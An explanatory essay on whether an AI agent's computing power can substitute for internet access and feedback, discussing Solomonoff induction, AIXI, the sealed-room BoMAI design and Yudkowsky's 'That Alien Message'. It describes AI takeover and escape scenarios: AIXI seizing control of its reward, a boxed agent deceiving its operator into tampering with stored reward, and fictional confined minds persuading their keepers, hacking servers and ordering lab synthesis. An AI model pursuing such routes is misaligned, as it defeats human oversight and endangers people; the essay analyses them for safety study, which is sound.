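# Computing power, internet access and feedback: can an AI agent learn its way to influence?

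## The question, and what counts as computing power, access, feedback and influence

An AI agent is a program that takes in information, chooses actions and carries them out, usually over many steps. Two things limit what it can achieve. One is computing power (compute), the amount of calculation it can do during training or while thinking about a problem. The other is contact with the world, which covers what it can observe, what it can try and what it learns from the results. The question is how far more compute can make up for limited contact. The answer matters for safety because a common precaution is to restrict what a capable system can reach.

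Writers on AI disagree widely about whether an AI agent could learn its way to influence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argues in *That Alien Message* (2008) that a good enough reasoner could work out how the world operates from very little data. The technology writer Kevin Kelly calls that outlook "thinkism" in an essay of the same name, and argues that real experiments take time that no intelligence can skip. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that the outside world limits how fast AI becomes useful and that people can keep control of it. Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI could defeat all of us combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, that a very large number of skilled AIs would be dangerous even if they could act only through the internet. Sienicki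 and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that intelligence alone does not make a system dangerous, and that much depends on what it can reach and what it is allowed to do.

Yudkowsky and Kelly disagree mainly about how an agent comes to know things, while Karnofsky assumes agents that already have skill and an internet connection. Someone could therefore agree with Kelly about cancer research and with Karnofsky about the internet.

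### One machine with three kinds of connection

Suppose an AI agent that reasons very fast runs on a machine in a locked room with no network. Its owner makes bicycle locks and wants to know whether a new model will sell in Leeds at £60. The machine holds a huge archive of text that ends last spring. The archive is *passive data*, meaning observations that the agent did not influence, including everything recorded before it existed. It covers bicycle thefts, the prices of older locks and how sales usually fall as prices rise, so the agent can infer a lot about likely sales. But the archive doesn't show that a rival firm cut its prices last week.

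Now the owner adds a search tool, which gives the machine *read access*, the ability to receive information from outside. The machine finds the rival's new price in a second, with hardly any calculation. It still can't look up what happens when this lock is offered at £60 in Leeds, because nobody has ever done that.

Finally the owner gives the machine accounts and money. This is *write access*, the ability to cause effects outside, such as sending messages, running code on other machines or spending money. The machine opens a web shop, shows a random half of its visitors a price of £60 and the other half £50, and counts the orders. This is an *intervention*, or experiment, because the machine sets a variable itself and observes the result. The order counts are *feedback*, information about the results of the agent's own action. The machine also has *influence*, the power to change what people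 do or what happens in the world, since some people in Leeds now own a lock that they would not otherwise have bought. An extreme example of this stage is the AI that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, imagines in *The Adolescence of Technology*. It works through a computer but can order materials, direct experiments, give people instructions and operate laboratory equipment, all with more skill than the most capable humans.

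In practice these stages blur. Whoever runs a search engine can read the queries sent to it, so read access usually brings a little write access with it. An agent that posts a thousand letters and never sees a reply has write access without feedback. A published drug trial is passive data for everyone who reads it later, even though the doctors who ran it were intervening.

### Why "no internet" is seldom "no information"

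Even in the locked room, the machine had two *channels*, or routes by which information or effects pass between an agent and the world. One was the archive. Today's language models learn by predicting enormous quantities of text, much of it from the web, so even a model with no network connection carries a large record of the world, including prices, manuals, arguments and the results of other people's experiments. The record is incomplete because it ends on some date and because, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, much of what an organisation knows is tacit and hasn't been written down in a form that a model could absorb passively.

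Sienicki and Sienicki count a human who acts on a system's output as a channel of influence, alongside software tools, communication interfaces and an organisation's workflows, so the owner was the other channel. If the owner sets the price at £60 because the machine recommended it, the machine has done roughly what it would have done with its own shop, though more slowly and with a person able to reconsider. If the owner comes back a month later with the sales figures, the machine has feedback as well. But what a user types to a deployed language model does not normally change the model's parameters, the numbers set by training, so the feedback is lost when the conversation ends unless the surrounding software stores it.

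So "disconnected" is a matter of degree. A machine whose answers nobody saw would be fully isolated but useless. For any other machine, isolation depends on how much passes through each channel, how long it takes, and how critically the person in the middle reads it.

### Knowing about the world and having power in it

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the word "intelligence" conflates capability, roughly what a system can do when given a task, with power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment". They think power is what matters for the effects of AI. Their evidence is that people today differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, yet can alter the planet's climate because of their knowledge, tools and technology. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely. They describe the worry about AI as a fear that rising capability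 will lead to rising power, and then to loss of control, and they want to break the link between capability and power.

The historical example supports the distinction but does not show that the two are far apart, since knowledge is on their own list of what made modern humans powerful. But people acquired that knowledge over centuries of building things and watching them fail, so the example does not support the idea that thought alone would have been enough.

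Sienicki and Sienicki make finer distinctions. In their scheme, capability, autonomy and access together give a system the potential to have serious effects outside itself. Autonomy is the extent to which the system can choose and carry out steps with little human intervention, and access is the set of channels open to it. They add persistence (how long the activity continues, and whether it retains information) and strategic competence (how well the system copes when others respond to what it does). They write these factors as a function, g(C, A, X, P, S), where X is access. They deliberately leave g unspecified and propose no scales, so nobody can calculate anything with the formula as it stands. They also do not claim that every factor must be high for harm to follow.

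It is still useful for distinguishing kinds of change. When the lock-maker's machine went from the locked room to the web shop, its capability in the narrow sense stayed the same, while its access and autonomy rose. For the present question, though, "access" is too coarse a term, because reading brings in what others already know, while writing makes experiments and influence possible. Sienicki and Sienicki come close to this distinction when they discuss a system with read-only access to a database. It cannot alter the records, but its output may still sway people or pass to software that has wider permissions.

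Both directions of contact also have a mathematical treatment. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, most of them at Google DeepMind, model an agent and its environment as two parties exchanging signals, actions A one way and observations O the other. *Empowerment* is the agent's ability to influence what it will later observe. Building on earlier work, they measure it with a quantity called directed information:

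I(A → O) = Σᵢ I(A₁…Aᵢ ; Oᵢ | O₁…Oᵢ₋₁)

At each step i, the term on the right measures how much the agent's actions so far reveal about the next observation, beyond what earlier observations already revealed. Empowerment is the largest total over all steps that the agent can reach through any behavior open to it. For example, if an agent can flip a switch and then see whether a lamp is lit, its empowerment is one bit per step when the switch controls the lamp and zero when it has no effect. *Plasticity* measures the reverse, how much observations shape what the agent does. Abel and colleagues prove that an agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment, and that the information flowing in the two directions adds up to all the information the agent and environment share, so a gain in one direction can come at the expense of the other.

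These definitions do not include speed of calculation. An agent is any rule that turns a history of signals into a choice of action, and if its actions never affect what it sees, its empowerment is zero however fast it runs. More compute can make better rules available, which helps an agent use a channel more fully, but it cannot increase the channel's capacity. Empowerment counts only effects that come back to the agent, so a machine whose owner follows its advice but never reports the outcome scores zero, even though its advice changes what the shops in Leeds sell. In this report, influence includes such effects.

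### Evidence in bits

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If somebody has picked a number from one to eight, asking "Is it above four?" leaves four candidates whatever the answer. A second question that halves the candidates leaves two, and a third leaves one. Twenty bits can single out one possibility among at most 2²⁰, or 1,048,576.

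A question can eliminate more than half of the candidates if the answer is lucky. With eight candidates, "Is it seven?" removes seven if the answer is yes. But the answer is yes only one time in eight, and a no removes just one candidate, so the question eliminates 1.75 on average, compared with four for a question that splits them evenly. Yudkowsky therefore states the limit as an expectation, saying that one more bit "cannot be expected to" eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. He accepts two further limits. A repetitive message contains no more information than its compressed version, and a bit with no correlation to some quantity carries no information about it. So an archive may contain trillions of bits and almost no information about last week's price cut. He disagrees with people who assume that human reasoning already comes near these limits.

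Real evidence is usually noisier than a straight answer. *How Much Evidence Does It Take?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives the example of a lottery with 131,115,985 possible combinations, one of which wins. A black box always beeps for the winning combination and beeps a quarter of the time for any other. A beep is therefore four times as likely for the winner, which makes it worth two bits. Beeps from ten independent boxes supply 20 bits, a likelihood ratio of about a million to one. But there are so many losing combinations that more than a hundred of them will pass all ten boxes by chance, so a combination that passes has less than a 1% chance of being the winner. Fourteen boxes (28 bits) raise that chance to two in three, and seventeen (34 bits) raise it above 99%.

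The number of bits a reasoner needs therefore depends on its *prior*, the weight it gives each hypothesis before it sees the data. If the draw were crooked and the player knew that the winner was one of sixteen combinations, four boxes would be enough for odds of about 17 to 1, even though the boxes would be no more accurate than before. A University of Edinburgh guide to weighing evidence explains that two people with different priors should still agree on how strongly an observation favours one hypothesis over another, provided they agree on what each hypothesis predicts. Much of the dispute over learning from little data is about whether a reasoner can have a good prior without getting it from earlier observations.

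An agent may also need less evidence to act on an idea than to believe it. One reader replied to Yudkowsky's essay that a ticket with a 1-in-132 chance of winning a typical lottery would be well worth buying. Similarly, an agent can reasonably try many approaches that are each unlikely to work if each attempt takes few resources, but it needs some way to make those attempts.

### How computation might stand in for contact

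One way is to extract more from data the agent already has. The lock-maker's archive might contain years of prices and sales for similar products, and a thorough enough analysis could find a pattern no human had noticed. This adds no new information, so it fails where the archive holds nothing related to the question.

Another use of computing power is to run a *simulator*, a program that predicts the results of actions so that an agent can practise without acting in the real world. Chess is ideal for this because a few lines of rules determine what every move does. The program AlphaZero learned chess through *self-play*, training in which an agent plays against copies of itself. Narayanan and Kapoor note that this took a few hours and needed little more than a description of the game and enough computing power. To simulate human judgement, developers can build a *reward model*: they train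 one model to predict how well people will receive an output, then use it to train another. The second model can practise against the first millions of times without a person judging each output. However, developers must first collect human ratings, and practice cannot correct a mistake that the ratings and the reward model share. Kelly similarly argues that scientists must check simulated cells and atoms against real ones, and can do so only as fast as the real processes happen.

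The remaining way is to choose fewer and better experiments. Suppose one of 1,024 blood samples contains a virus and each test takes a day. Testing the samples one at a time takes about 512 days on average. A technician who mixes small amounts from half the samples, tests the mixture, and repeats this with whichever half contains the virus will find it in ten days. No choice of tests can guarantee finding it in fewer, and somebody still has to draw and mix the blood. The saving is worth most where experiments are expensive. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the firmest limits in fields such as drug testing and economic policy, where experiments involve people, and societies will probably not let the number of experiments grow quickly.

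## An ideal agent with unlimited computing power

An agent with unlimited computing power should be the clearest test of whether calculation can replace contact with the world. Mathematicians have defined such an agent precisely enough to prove what it can and cannot learn. Ray Solomonoff, a founder of algorithmic information theory, published its method of prediction in 1964. In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended the method to an agent that acts, which he called AIXI. No physical computer could run either of them, but AIXI is useful here because a shortage of computation can't be the cause of any failure to learn.

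### Predicting with every program at once

Solomonoff induction predicts the next bit in a sequence of ones and zeros, which can encode any kind of data. It works as follows.

1. Fix a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program, and write its programs in binary.
2. Keep every program whose output begins with the data seen so far.
3. Give each of these programs a weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is its length in bits, so that each extra bit halves the weight.
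4. Add up the weights of the programs that print a 1 next, and separately of those that print a 0. The predicted probabilities of 1 and 0 are in proportion to these totals.

Suppose only two programs fitted the data, one of 10 bits that prints a 1 next and one of 13 bits that prints a 0. Their weights would be 1/1,024 and 1/8,192, a ratio of 8 to 1, so the predicted probability of a 1 would be 8/9. In reality, infinitely many programs fit any data. Some just contain the data as a list and then print something arbitrary, but these are long, so they have little effect on the prediction once the data has a shorter explanation.

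The weights are a prior that doesn't depend on earlier observations. If each bit of a program were chosen by a coin toss, a program of length ℓ would come up with probability 2^−ℓ. The prior depends on the choice of computer, because a program that is short on one machine may be longer on another. This matters little for prediction. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that when a program fully determines the sequence, switching computers changes the number of wrong predictions only by a constant.

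### The limit on prediction errors

In 1978 Solomonoff proved a theorem that compares his predictor with someone who already knows the process generating the data. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) gives it with its exact constant. Call the true process μ, Solomonoff's predictor M, and the length in bits of the shortest program for the true process K(μ). Then

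E Σₜ (M(next bit is 1) − μ(next bit is 1))² ≤ K(μ) × (ln 2)/2

where the sum runs over every step of the sequence and E means the expected value. If the data come from a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, μ gives 0.6 at every step, and a prediction of 0.6 counts as no error, although nobody can foresee the individual tosses.

Since (ln 2)/2 is about 0.347, the total expected squared error for a process with a 1,000-bit description is at most about 347, however long the sequence. Over a billion bits, that averages less than one in two million per prediction, and the expected number of predictions that miss by 0.1 or more is below 35,000.

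The total squared error is finite because the true program's share of the total weight can grow only by a limited amount. The program for the true process starts with a weight of at least 2^−1,000. Whenever M's prediction differs from the true probability, that program's share rises on average, because it predicted the data better. The share can't exceed one, so its natural logarithm can rise by at most 1,000 × ln 2, or about 693. The squared error at each step is at most half the expected rise in that logarithm, so the expected total is at most about 347.

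This is strong formal support for Yudkowsky's view that a good enough reasoner needs little data, and his example of a superintelligence watching webcam footage of a falling apple relies on a reasoner of roughly this kind. But a thousand bits is only 125 characters of ordinary text, and the shortest program that generates a real archive of prices or letters would be far longer. The bound is also weak at the start. A forecaster who always says "one half" has a squared error of at most 0.25 per bit, so the theorem does not guarantee that M does any better over the first 1,386 bits. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* therefore treats the theorem as a reason to use the method on long sequences with short descriptions. The theorem also does not give a point after which the errors stop. It limits only the expected total, so later errors are small for most histories rather than all of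 them, as *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* notes.

The guarantee weakens further if only part of the data follows a rule. For example, if every bit in a sequence appears twice, as in 00 11 00 00 11, but the choice of each pair follows no computable process, the second bit of each pair is still easy to predict. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, report that the errors on such bits shrink to zero, but that the earlier bound on their total squared size grows exponentially with the length of the program for the pattern. Each extra bit in the program therefore multiplies the bound, whereas in Solomonoff's theorem it adds a constant of about one third. Bauwens and Kuznetsov also prove a much better bound, polynomial in the program's length, for rules that a program can compute within a fixed time limit.

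### Facts that leave no trace in the data

The theorem covers predictions of what the predictor will observe. Suppose that two programs both print the locked-room machine's archive exactly, but only one of them models a world in which the rival firm cut its prices. If the machine never receives anything that the price cut affected, the two programs keep making identical predictions. Their relative weights never change, so if the programs are equally long, they remain equally likely however much the machine calculates. Solomonoff's predictor can have a total error of zero here without determining the rival's price.

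The theorem also applies only to a predictor that observes without acting, so it gives no guarantee about predictions of what would happen if somebody intervened. Hutter had to add actions to deal with that.

### AIXI

AIXI and its environment take turns. At each step t the agent sends an action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₜ, a number. The programs that AIXI considers read the agent's actions and print percepts, so each one is a complete hypothesis about how the world responds to whatever the agent does. If the agent will act until step m, its choice at step t is

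aₜ = arg max(aₜ) Σ(eₜ) max(aₜ₊₁) Σ(eₜ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) (rₜ + … + rₘ) Σ(p) 2^−ℓ(p)

where the last sum covers every program p that prints the percepts e₁…eₘ when it reads the actions a₁…aₘ. The formula is easiest to read from the right. AIXI takes a possible future, meaning a full list of actions and percepts up to step m, and gives it the combined weight of all programs that would produce it. It multiplies that weight by the total reward the future contains. Working back from the last step, it adds up over the percepts it might receive and assumes that it will choose the best action each time. It then takes the action that comes out highest, observes the actual result, discards the programs that predicted something else and starts the calculation again.

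No computer, however powerful, could run AIXI exactly. Leike and Hutter prove in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) that AIXI is not even limit computable, meaning no program can keep revising its guesses and always eventually settle on AIXI's choice. A version that is allowed to fall short of the best expected reward by a small margin is limit computable. More computing power would therefore bring a real machine closer to that version, though nobody could tell when its answers had stopped changing for good.

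AIXI keeps a form of Solomonoff's guarantee. Its predictions of the reward from its own behaviour become correct over time, with few errors. However, as Leike and Hutter explain, the guarantee generally doesn't extend to the value of actions that AIXI never tries.

### Why more computation does not make the agent explore

An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the gap between its expected reward and the best it could obtain from its current position shrinks to zero. A weaker standard requires only that the gap shrink to zero on average over time. Hutter conjectured that AIXI met the weaker standard. Orseau proved in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010) that AIXI can be suboptimal, and that the same is true with an infinite horizon and with any fixed prior.

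The proof shows that AIXI eventually stops exploring. Suppose there are two actions, and in one environment the second is worthless. AIXI tries it occasionally, for the last time at step 5,000. A second environment is identical until step 5,000, after which the second action gives a high reward. AIXI has received the same percepts in both environments, so it behaves the same way in both and never discovers the reward. It stopped because each test gives up some reward, and after enough bad results the chance of finding something better no longer justified that loss. More computation would not change the decision, because AIXI already makes this comparison perfectly.

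Leike and Hutter show how badly this can go with what they call a "dogmatic" prior. A small example with the weights from their proof makes the mechanism clear. An agent has two levers, and it values a plan by its average reward per step. Its prior contains two hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Weight | Reward for pressing left | Result of pressing right once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trap | 20/21 | 0.1 each time | 0 forever, whatever the agent does |
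| No trap | 1/21 | 0.1 each time | 1 each time from then on |

Pressing left forever gives a reward of 0.1 per step. Pressing right gives 1 per step with probability 1/21 and nothing otherwise, an expected reward of about 0.048, so the agent presses left. It receives 0.1, as both hypotheses predicted, so the odds of a trap stay at 20 to 1, even after a million presses. If there is no trap, the agent misses nine-tenths of the available reward at every step, although pressing right once would have shown that there was none.

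Leike and Hutter's general theorem is much stronger. For any computable way of behaving and any small number ε, they construct a prior that gives weight to every computable environment but makes AIXI stick to that behaviour as long as it expects more than ε reward from it. They do this by adding an environment that looks ordinary until the agent deviates and gives no reward from then on. For instance, such a prior can make AIXI predict every third bit of a sequence correctly and get the others wrong, although random guessing would score higher.

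Leike and Hutter acknowledge that such a prior is unnatural, but they have no accepted test for what makes a prior natural. It is also close to ordinary priors by the measure that Solomonoff's theory uses. With ε at 0.05, as in the lever example, a program written for an ordinary computer needs at most five extra bits to run on the dogmatic one. Five bits would add less than two to Solomonoff's limit on total squared error, which would hardly affect a predictor, but the agent may lose most of its reward. Choosing a better prior does not remove the problem. Leike's later work, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), states that maximising expected reward under any prior that gives every environment some weight leads to too little exploration for asymptotic optimality.

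Researchers can add a separate rule that makes the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its weight and acts for a while as if it were true. In the lever example, this agent would press the right lever after about 21 rounds on average. It would then collect the full reward if there were no trap, and ruin itself if there were one. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent In General Environments*, present an agent whose expected reward approaches the best possible in every computable environment, provided it plans only a limited distance ahead. Such guarantees can require serious risks. Leike and Hutter describe an exploring agent that must sometimes take actions it estimates are probably very harmful or dangerous. They add that an agent can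 technically satisfy the weaker standard by walking into a trap, because nothing better is available once it is there. In an online discussion of *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, one participant accepts that there is a basic trade-off between learning and staying safe, and suggests that a more experienced "parent" could help the agent with it.

The difficulty is less severe where mistakes are reversible. Leike and Hutter note that an agent like AIXI becomes optimal without any added exploration if it cares about an ever longer future and its environment belongs to a class in which it can always get back to where it was. In the lever example, which falls outside that class, the agent is missing the result of a single action. A record of somebody else pressing the lever might also supply this information, but only if, under the agent's prior, what happened to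 that person is evidence about what would happen to the agent.

### An agent rewarded only inside a sealed room

AIXI's limited exploration does not make it safe. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020) argue in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* that AIXI would eventually seek power over the world to control its own reward. They give the reasoning in a longer version of the same work, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021). AIXI considers every computable hypothesis, including the true one that its reward depends on which key somebody presses on a certain computer. That hypothesis will probably come to dominate its beliefs. If some sequence of actions would let AIXI take over the keyboard permanently, it will find that sequence and carry it out. The argument assumes that such a sequence exists and that AIXI learns enough about the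 relevant actions to trust it. The results on exploration cast some doubt on the second assumption.

Cohen and colleagues designed an alternative called BoMAI, for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. BoMAI works in episodes of fixed length. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends at once and its remaining rewards are zero. BoMAI chooses actions to maximise the reward from the current episode only.

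BoMAI relies on a second person, a mentor, for the exploration that AIXI's calculations don't produce. The mentor chooses the actions for whole episodes, and BoMAI is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more from such an episode. Because it starts with finite uncertainty, it has only a finite amount to learn, so the mentor's episodes become rare. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI's reward eventually at least matches the mentor's.

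BoMAI never observes the outside world directly, but a sufficiently advanced version would infer that there is one, because what happens outside between episodes affects what the operator types in the next. Cohen and colleagues suggest that if the operator typed in enough relevant data on cancer, BoMAI would build an accurate model of the disease, including the likely effects of treatments, and could propose research that the mentor would never have thought of. They expect it to do far better than a human because they suspect that nobody comes close to learning everything they could from what they observe. Yudkowsky makes the same claim, and here too it is a conjecture, since the theorem guarantees only that BoMAI will match the mentor.

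BoMAI has no reason to use this knowledge to gain power outside, because its actions can't affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then the operator has already given every reward that it is trying to maximise. But this only helps if BoMAI's own model of the world reflects it. Its model could instead treat the number stored in the computer's memory as the reward, rather than the one the operator typed. Under that model, BoMAI might gain by tricking the operator into starting some process after leaving the room that later altered the memory. As long as nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models fit every past observation equally well.

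Cohen and colleagues deal with this through the prior, by penalising each hypothesis for the memory it uses during an episode. A model of just the room needs a limited amount, because the room can be in only so many states, and it can compute any changes in the outside world between episodes. A model in which outside events feed back into the current reward must also track those events during the episode. They prove that, as the penalty becomes more severe, the probability approaches 1 that BoMAI will from some episode onwards always plan with a "benign" model. In a benign model, the rewards in an episode never depend on outside events that BoMAI's actions in that episode caused.

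This result depends on several assumptions. The true environment and the mentor's true behaviour must be among the hypotheses that BoMAI considers, which is why no real computer could run it. The room must not leak information, and nobody may have tampered with the computer. The most distinctive assumption is that any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign takes more memory than the true one. The evidence for this is thin. For ten simple simulated tasks, the 2021 paper compares the number of variables in the task with the width of the smallest neural network that performed above the median on it. Larger tasks generally needed wider networks, from 20 units for a task with two variables to 1,600 for one with 24. But another task with 24 variables needed only 400, and none of the comparisons tested the assumption itself, which is about adding the outside world to a model of the room.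 Cohen and colleagues say they are not claiming to settle the matter.

The theorem also concerns BoMAI's incentives, not its influence, since the operator can still act on its proposals outside the room. BoMAI's reward depends on whether the operator finds the answer convincing, so a wrong answer that the operator can't recognize as wrong would score as well as a right one. Cohen and colleagues think people could correct this fault by trial and error, for example by asking BoMAI in a later episode for the best case against its earlier proposal. They have only informal arguments about the period before BoMAI's planning becomes reliably benign. They expect it to learn that it gets no more reward once the door opens well before it knows enough about the outside world to make detailed plans there.

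### An agent inside the world it models

AIXI's definition places it outside its environment. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not think that the game is simulating them. Nothing in the environment can overwrite AIXI's way of choosing actions. A real agent runs on hardware that uses electricity, occupies a building and can be damaged or switched off. It also takes time to think, while AIXI's environment waits until AIXI finishes calculating, so Kelly's objection that the world has its own pace does not apply to AIXI.

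The objection also has a technical form. Solomonoff's guarantee requires the true process to be among the hypotheses, but AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers. Its hypotheses therefore don't include a world that contains AIXI or a second agent of the same kind.

Several researchers have tried to repair this. Benja Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave both the agent and its hypotheses access to a "reflective oracle", a hypothetical device that answers questions about machines that can themselves consult it. The agent is then only as hard to compute as the environments it models, so its hypotheses can include a world that contains it. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach, partly because a randomised procedure can approximate it, with better answers the longer it runs. But the approach still assumes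 unlimited computation, and they find it unclear how such an agent would treat the possibility of improving itself. Another version, Self-AIXI, is uncertain about both its environment and its own behaviour, and predicts both. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went furthest, treating the agent as just some of the bits in the environment's computation. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little.

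Wyeth and Hutter study the most direct repair, which is to apply Solomonoff's prior to actions and percepts together, as one sequence. They test it on a trivial environment that returns the agent's action, 0 or 1, as its reward. A person would see this rule after a few steps, but Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequences of actions the agent's predictor never becomes reliably confident of it. The problem is the same as with doubled bits, since the rewards follow a simple rule but the actions need not. Rescaling the predictor's probabilities so that they always add up to one lets it learn every environment that involves no randomness. The harmful action sequences are also ones that an adversary would have to pick, and Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether an agent choosing its own actions would ever produce them.

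These repairs change what the agent can represent, but would not by themselves make it explore. Leike and Hutter's results apply to agents that plan with a prior over environments in general, so an agent inside the world could also start with a prior that keeps it from ever pressing the right lever. The sealed-room theorem is more vulnerable to the objection. It assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer, but the stored reward is part of the same physical world as the operator, who leaves the room at the end of every episode.

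## The alien message and the falling apple

Yudkowsky uses a story, *That Alien Message*, to argue that much can be learned from very little data. Humanity represents an AI in a sealed room, and slow-thinking aliens outside represent its developers. The average human IQ in the story is 140 on the present scale, and one person in a thousand is as gifted as Einstein.

One day, stars begin to jump in brightness, one each second, always up or down by a factor of exactly 256. Astronomers record each jump as a bit. They don't know the format, so they look for repetition. Each group of 32 bits closely resembles the next, and after 16,384 bits the sequence roughly repeats, which suggests rows of 512 groups. The flickering stops after 256 rows. That makes 32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits, about half a megabyte, which took a month and a half to arrive.

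During the ten years before the next grid arrives, two explanations remain. The grid is either a flat projection of objects in a five-dimensional space or a cellular automaton, a pattern of cells that changes by a fixed rule. To catch theories that fit only the data they came from, researchers show gifted students the first 32 rows and check how well the students' models predict the other 224. The first 128 bits of the second grid fit small movements of the five-dimensional objects and rule out the leading automaton theories. Physicists then guess at laws of motion. The third grid lets them see changes in speed, and they have to make a major revision. The fourth adds little, and the next three look almost exactly as expected.

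All this takes about seventy years. Yudkowsky later equates half a billion human years with three alien days, so those seventy years last less than a twentieth of a second for the aliens.

Yudkowsky then applies the lesson to a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human, that watches a falling apple through a webcam. By the third frame, he claims, it would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory that gravity is the curvature of space and time, though it might rank Newton's theory higher. It might even guess general relativity from a single frame that showed a bent blade of grass. His reasons are that the laws of physics are short, that Riemann had worked out the necessary geometry before Einstein needed it, and that Einstein was nowhere near the limit of what a reasoner could extract from data. But he would also bet, though not at extreme odds, that even a superintelligence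 would never come close to that limit.

### What the story's humans need before they can act

After the seventh grid, the humans understand a good deal of alien physics but have no effect on the aliens. Millennia later, they recognise that some of the objects are creatures with tentacles, trying to teach them the word "rock". The aliens don't explain how to signal back until another million years have passed, which is nearly nine minutes for the aliens.

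The rest is quick by alien standards. The humans take about thirty alien minutes to learn the aliens' psychology and persuade them to grant internet access, then five more to work out the network's protocols. They break into some servers, read a handful of physics papers, and learn more from the aliens' experiments than the aliens did. They spend about a century on the alien version of protein folding, which is how a chain of molecules folds into its working shape, and test designs in simulation. Then they send disguised orders to laboratories and use stolen money to pay a stranger to mix some vials that arrive by mail. The mixture assembles itself into tiny machines, which build better machines.

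The humans in Yudkowsky's story do everything sooner because they think fast, but they can't take over until they have a way to reply, other people's experimental results, and someone to do physical work for them. The story therefore supports two claims, one about inferring physics from a small amount of passive data and another about how little contact a fast reasoner needs before it can do harm.

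Several readers objected that the humans also start with knowledge of their own world, including thousands of years of science. Yudkowsky anticipates part of this objection, arguing that mathematicians who had never seen a three-dimensional object would still have invented vector spaces and projections, and so would think of the right hypothesis. That is plausible for geometry but less plausible for working out how the aliens think, because the story's evolutionary psychologists rely on what they know about life on Earth.

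### Attempts to decode real messages

People have tried the first part of the story on a small scale. In May 2023 a European Space Agency craft orbiting Mars transmitted a simulated alien signal for an art project by Daniela de Paulis. According to ESA's *Alien signal decoded* (2024), about 5,000 volunteers extracted the message from the raw radio data in ten days. In June 2024, more than a year after the transmission, a father and daughter found that the message depicted five amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. A real alien message would probably be harder to interpret, because the artist was human and chose molecules familiar to chemists. But we can learn little about the limits of a superintelligence from volunteers of ordinary ability.

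An online contest in June 2022 went faster. Participants had two weeks to find the rule behind a file of numbers, and they found it in two days. The organiser admitted the puzzle was too easy, because the file used a standard number format and recorded every step of the process that generated it. A webcam video, by contrast, records only the surface of a much larger process.

Working out the layout of a grid is probably the easiest stage. *Here's how we could begin decoding an alien message using math* (Hutson, 2023) describes a method that looks for order in a string of bits to recover the number and size of the message's dimensions. Its example is the 1,679-bit message that the Arecibo radio telescope sent into space in 1974, which contains a drawing of a person and the DNA double helix. But finding the layout does not give a reader the meaning, since they could find the correct width of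 that drawing without knowing that the figure in it represents a person.

### What three frames of an apple contain

In April 2023 the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, published a detailed reply to the claim about the apple. titotal takes the claim to mean that three frames, with no other information, would make Newton's law of gravity a leading hypothesis, and that one frame of an apple and one of grass would give Einstein's theory a fairly high probability.

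titotal grants the superintelligence a lot. It can work out the image format. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the patterns near its centre shift further than those near its edges, and some vanish on one side as others appear on the opposite side. That is enough to suggest a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame reveals acceleration. At 30 frames per second, an apple dropped from rest has fallen about 5 mm by the second frame and 22 mm by the third, so it covered 5 mm in the first interval and 16 mm in the next. (The superintelligence would measure this in pixels and frames, since it doesn't know the size of a pixel or the length of a second.) A fourth frame shows whether the speed keeps growing at the same rate.

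After that, each frame adds less. titotal asks what frame 2,001 could contain that the first 2,000 did not, and points out that in a dark room with the lens cap on, a 400-megapixel camera is hardly better than a toy one. In Yudkowsky's story, too, the fourth to seventh grids add almost nothing. The two agree that new information runs out quickly but disagree about how much the physicists could know by then.

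titotal's main objection is that too many explanations fit the video. The camera could be on a spaceship that is accelerating upwards. The ground could push or pull on everything with a constant force. Objects could have some invisible property, like electric charge, that draws them to the ground, or they could simply speed up by nature until something stops them. To prefer Newton's explanation, the superintelligence must suppose that there is an object out of view, about 25 orders of magnitude more massive than the apple, whose centre is millions of times further away than anything in the picture. A commenter replied that this is less far-fetched than it sounds, because any sensible reasoner assumes the world continues beyond the edge of the frame, and a reasoner that has thought of attraction between masses will soon think of planets.

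Even then, the video does not show how attraction depends on distance. It could weaken with the square of the distance, as Newton held, or with the cube, or not at all. Commenters pointed out that the inverse square is the natural choice in three dimensions, because an influence that spreads evenly in all directions weakens as the sphere it covers grows in area. titotal accepted that the inverse square would be worth considering, but saw no evidence in three frames that the force varies. Under Newton's law, an apple one metre closer to the ground weighs about three parts in ten million more, which is far too small a difference for a webcam to detect.

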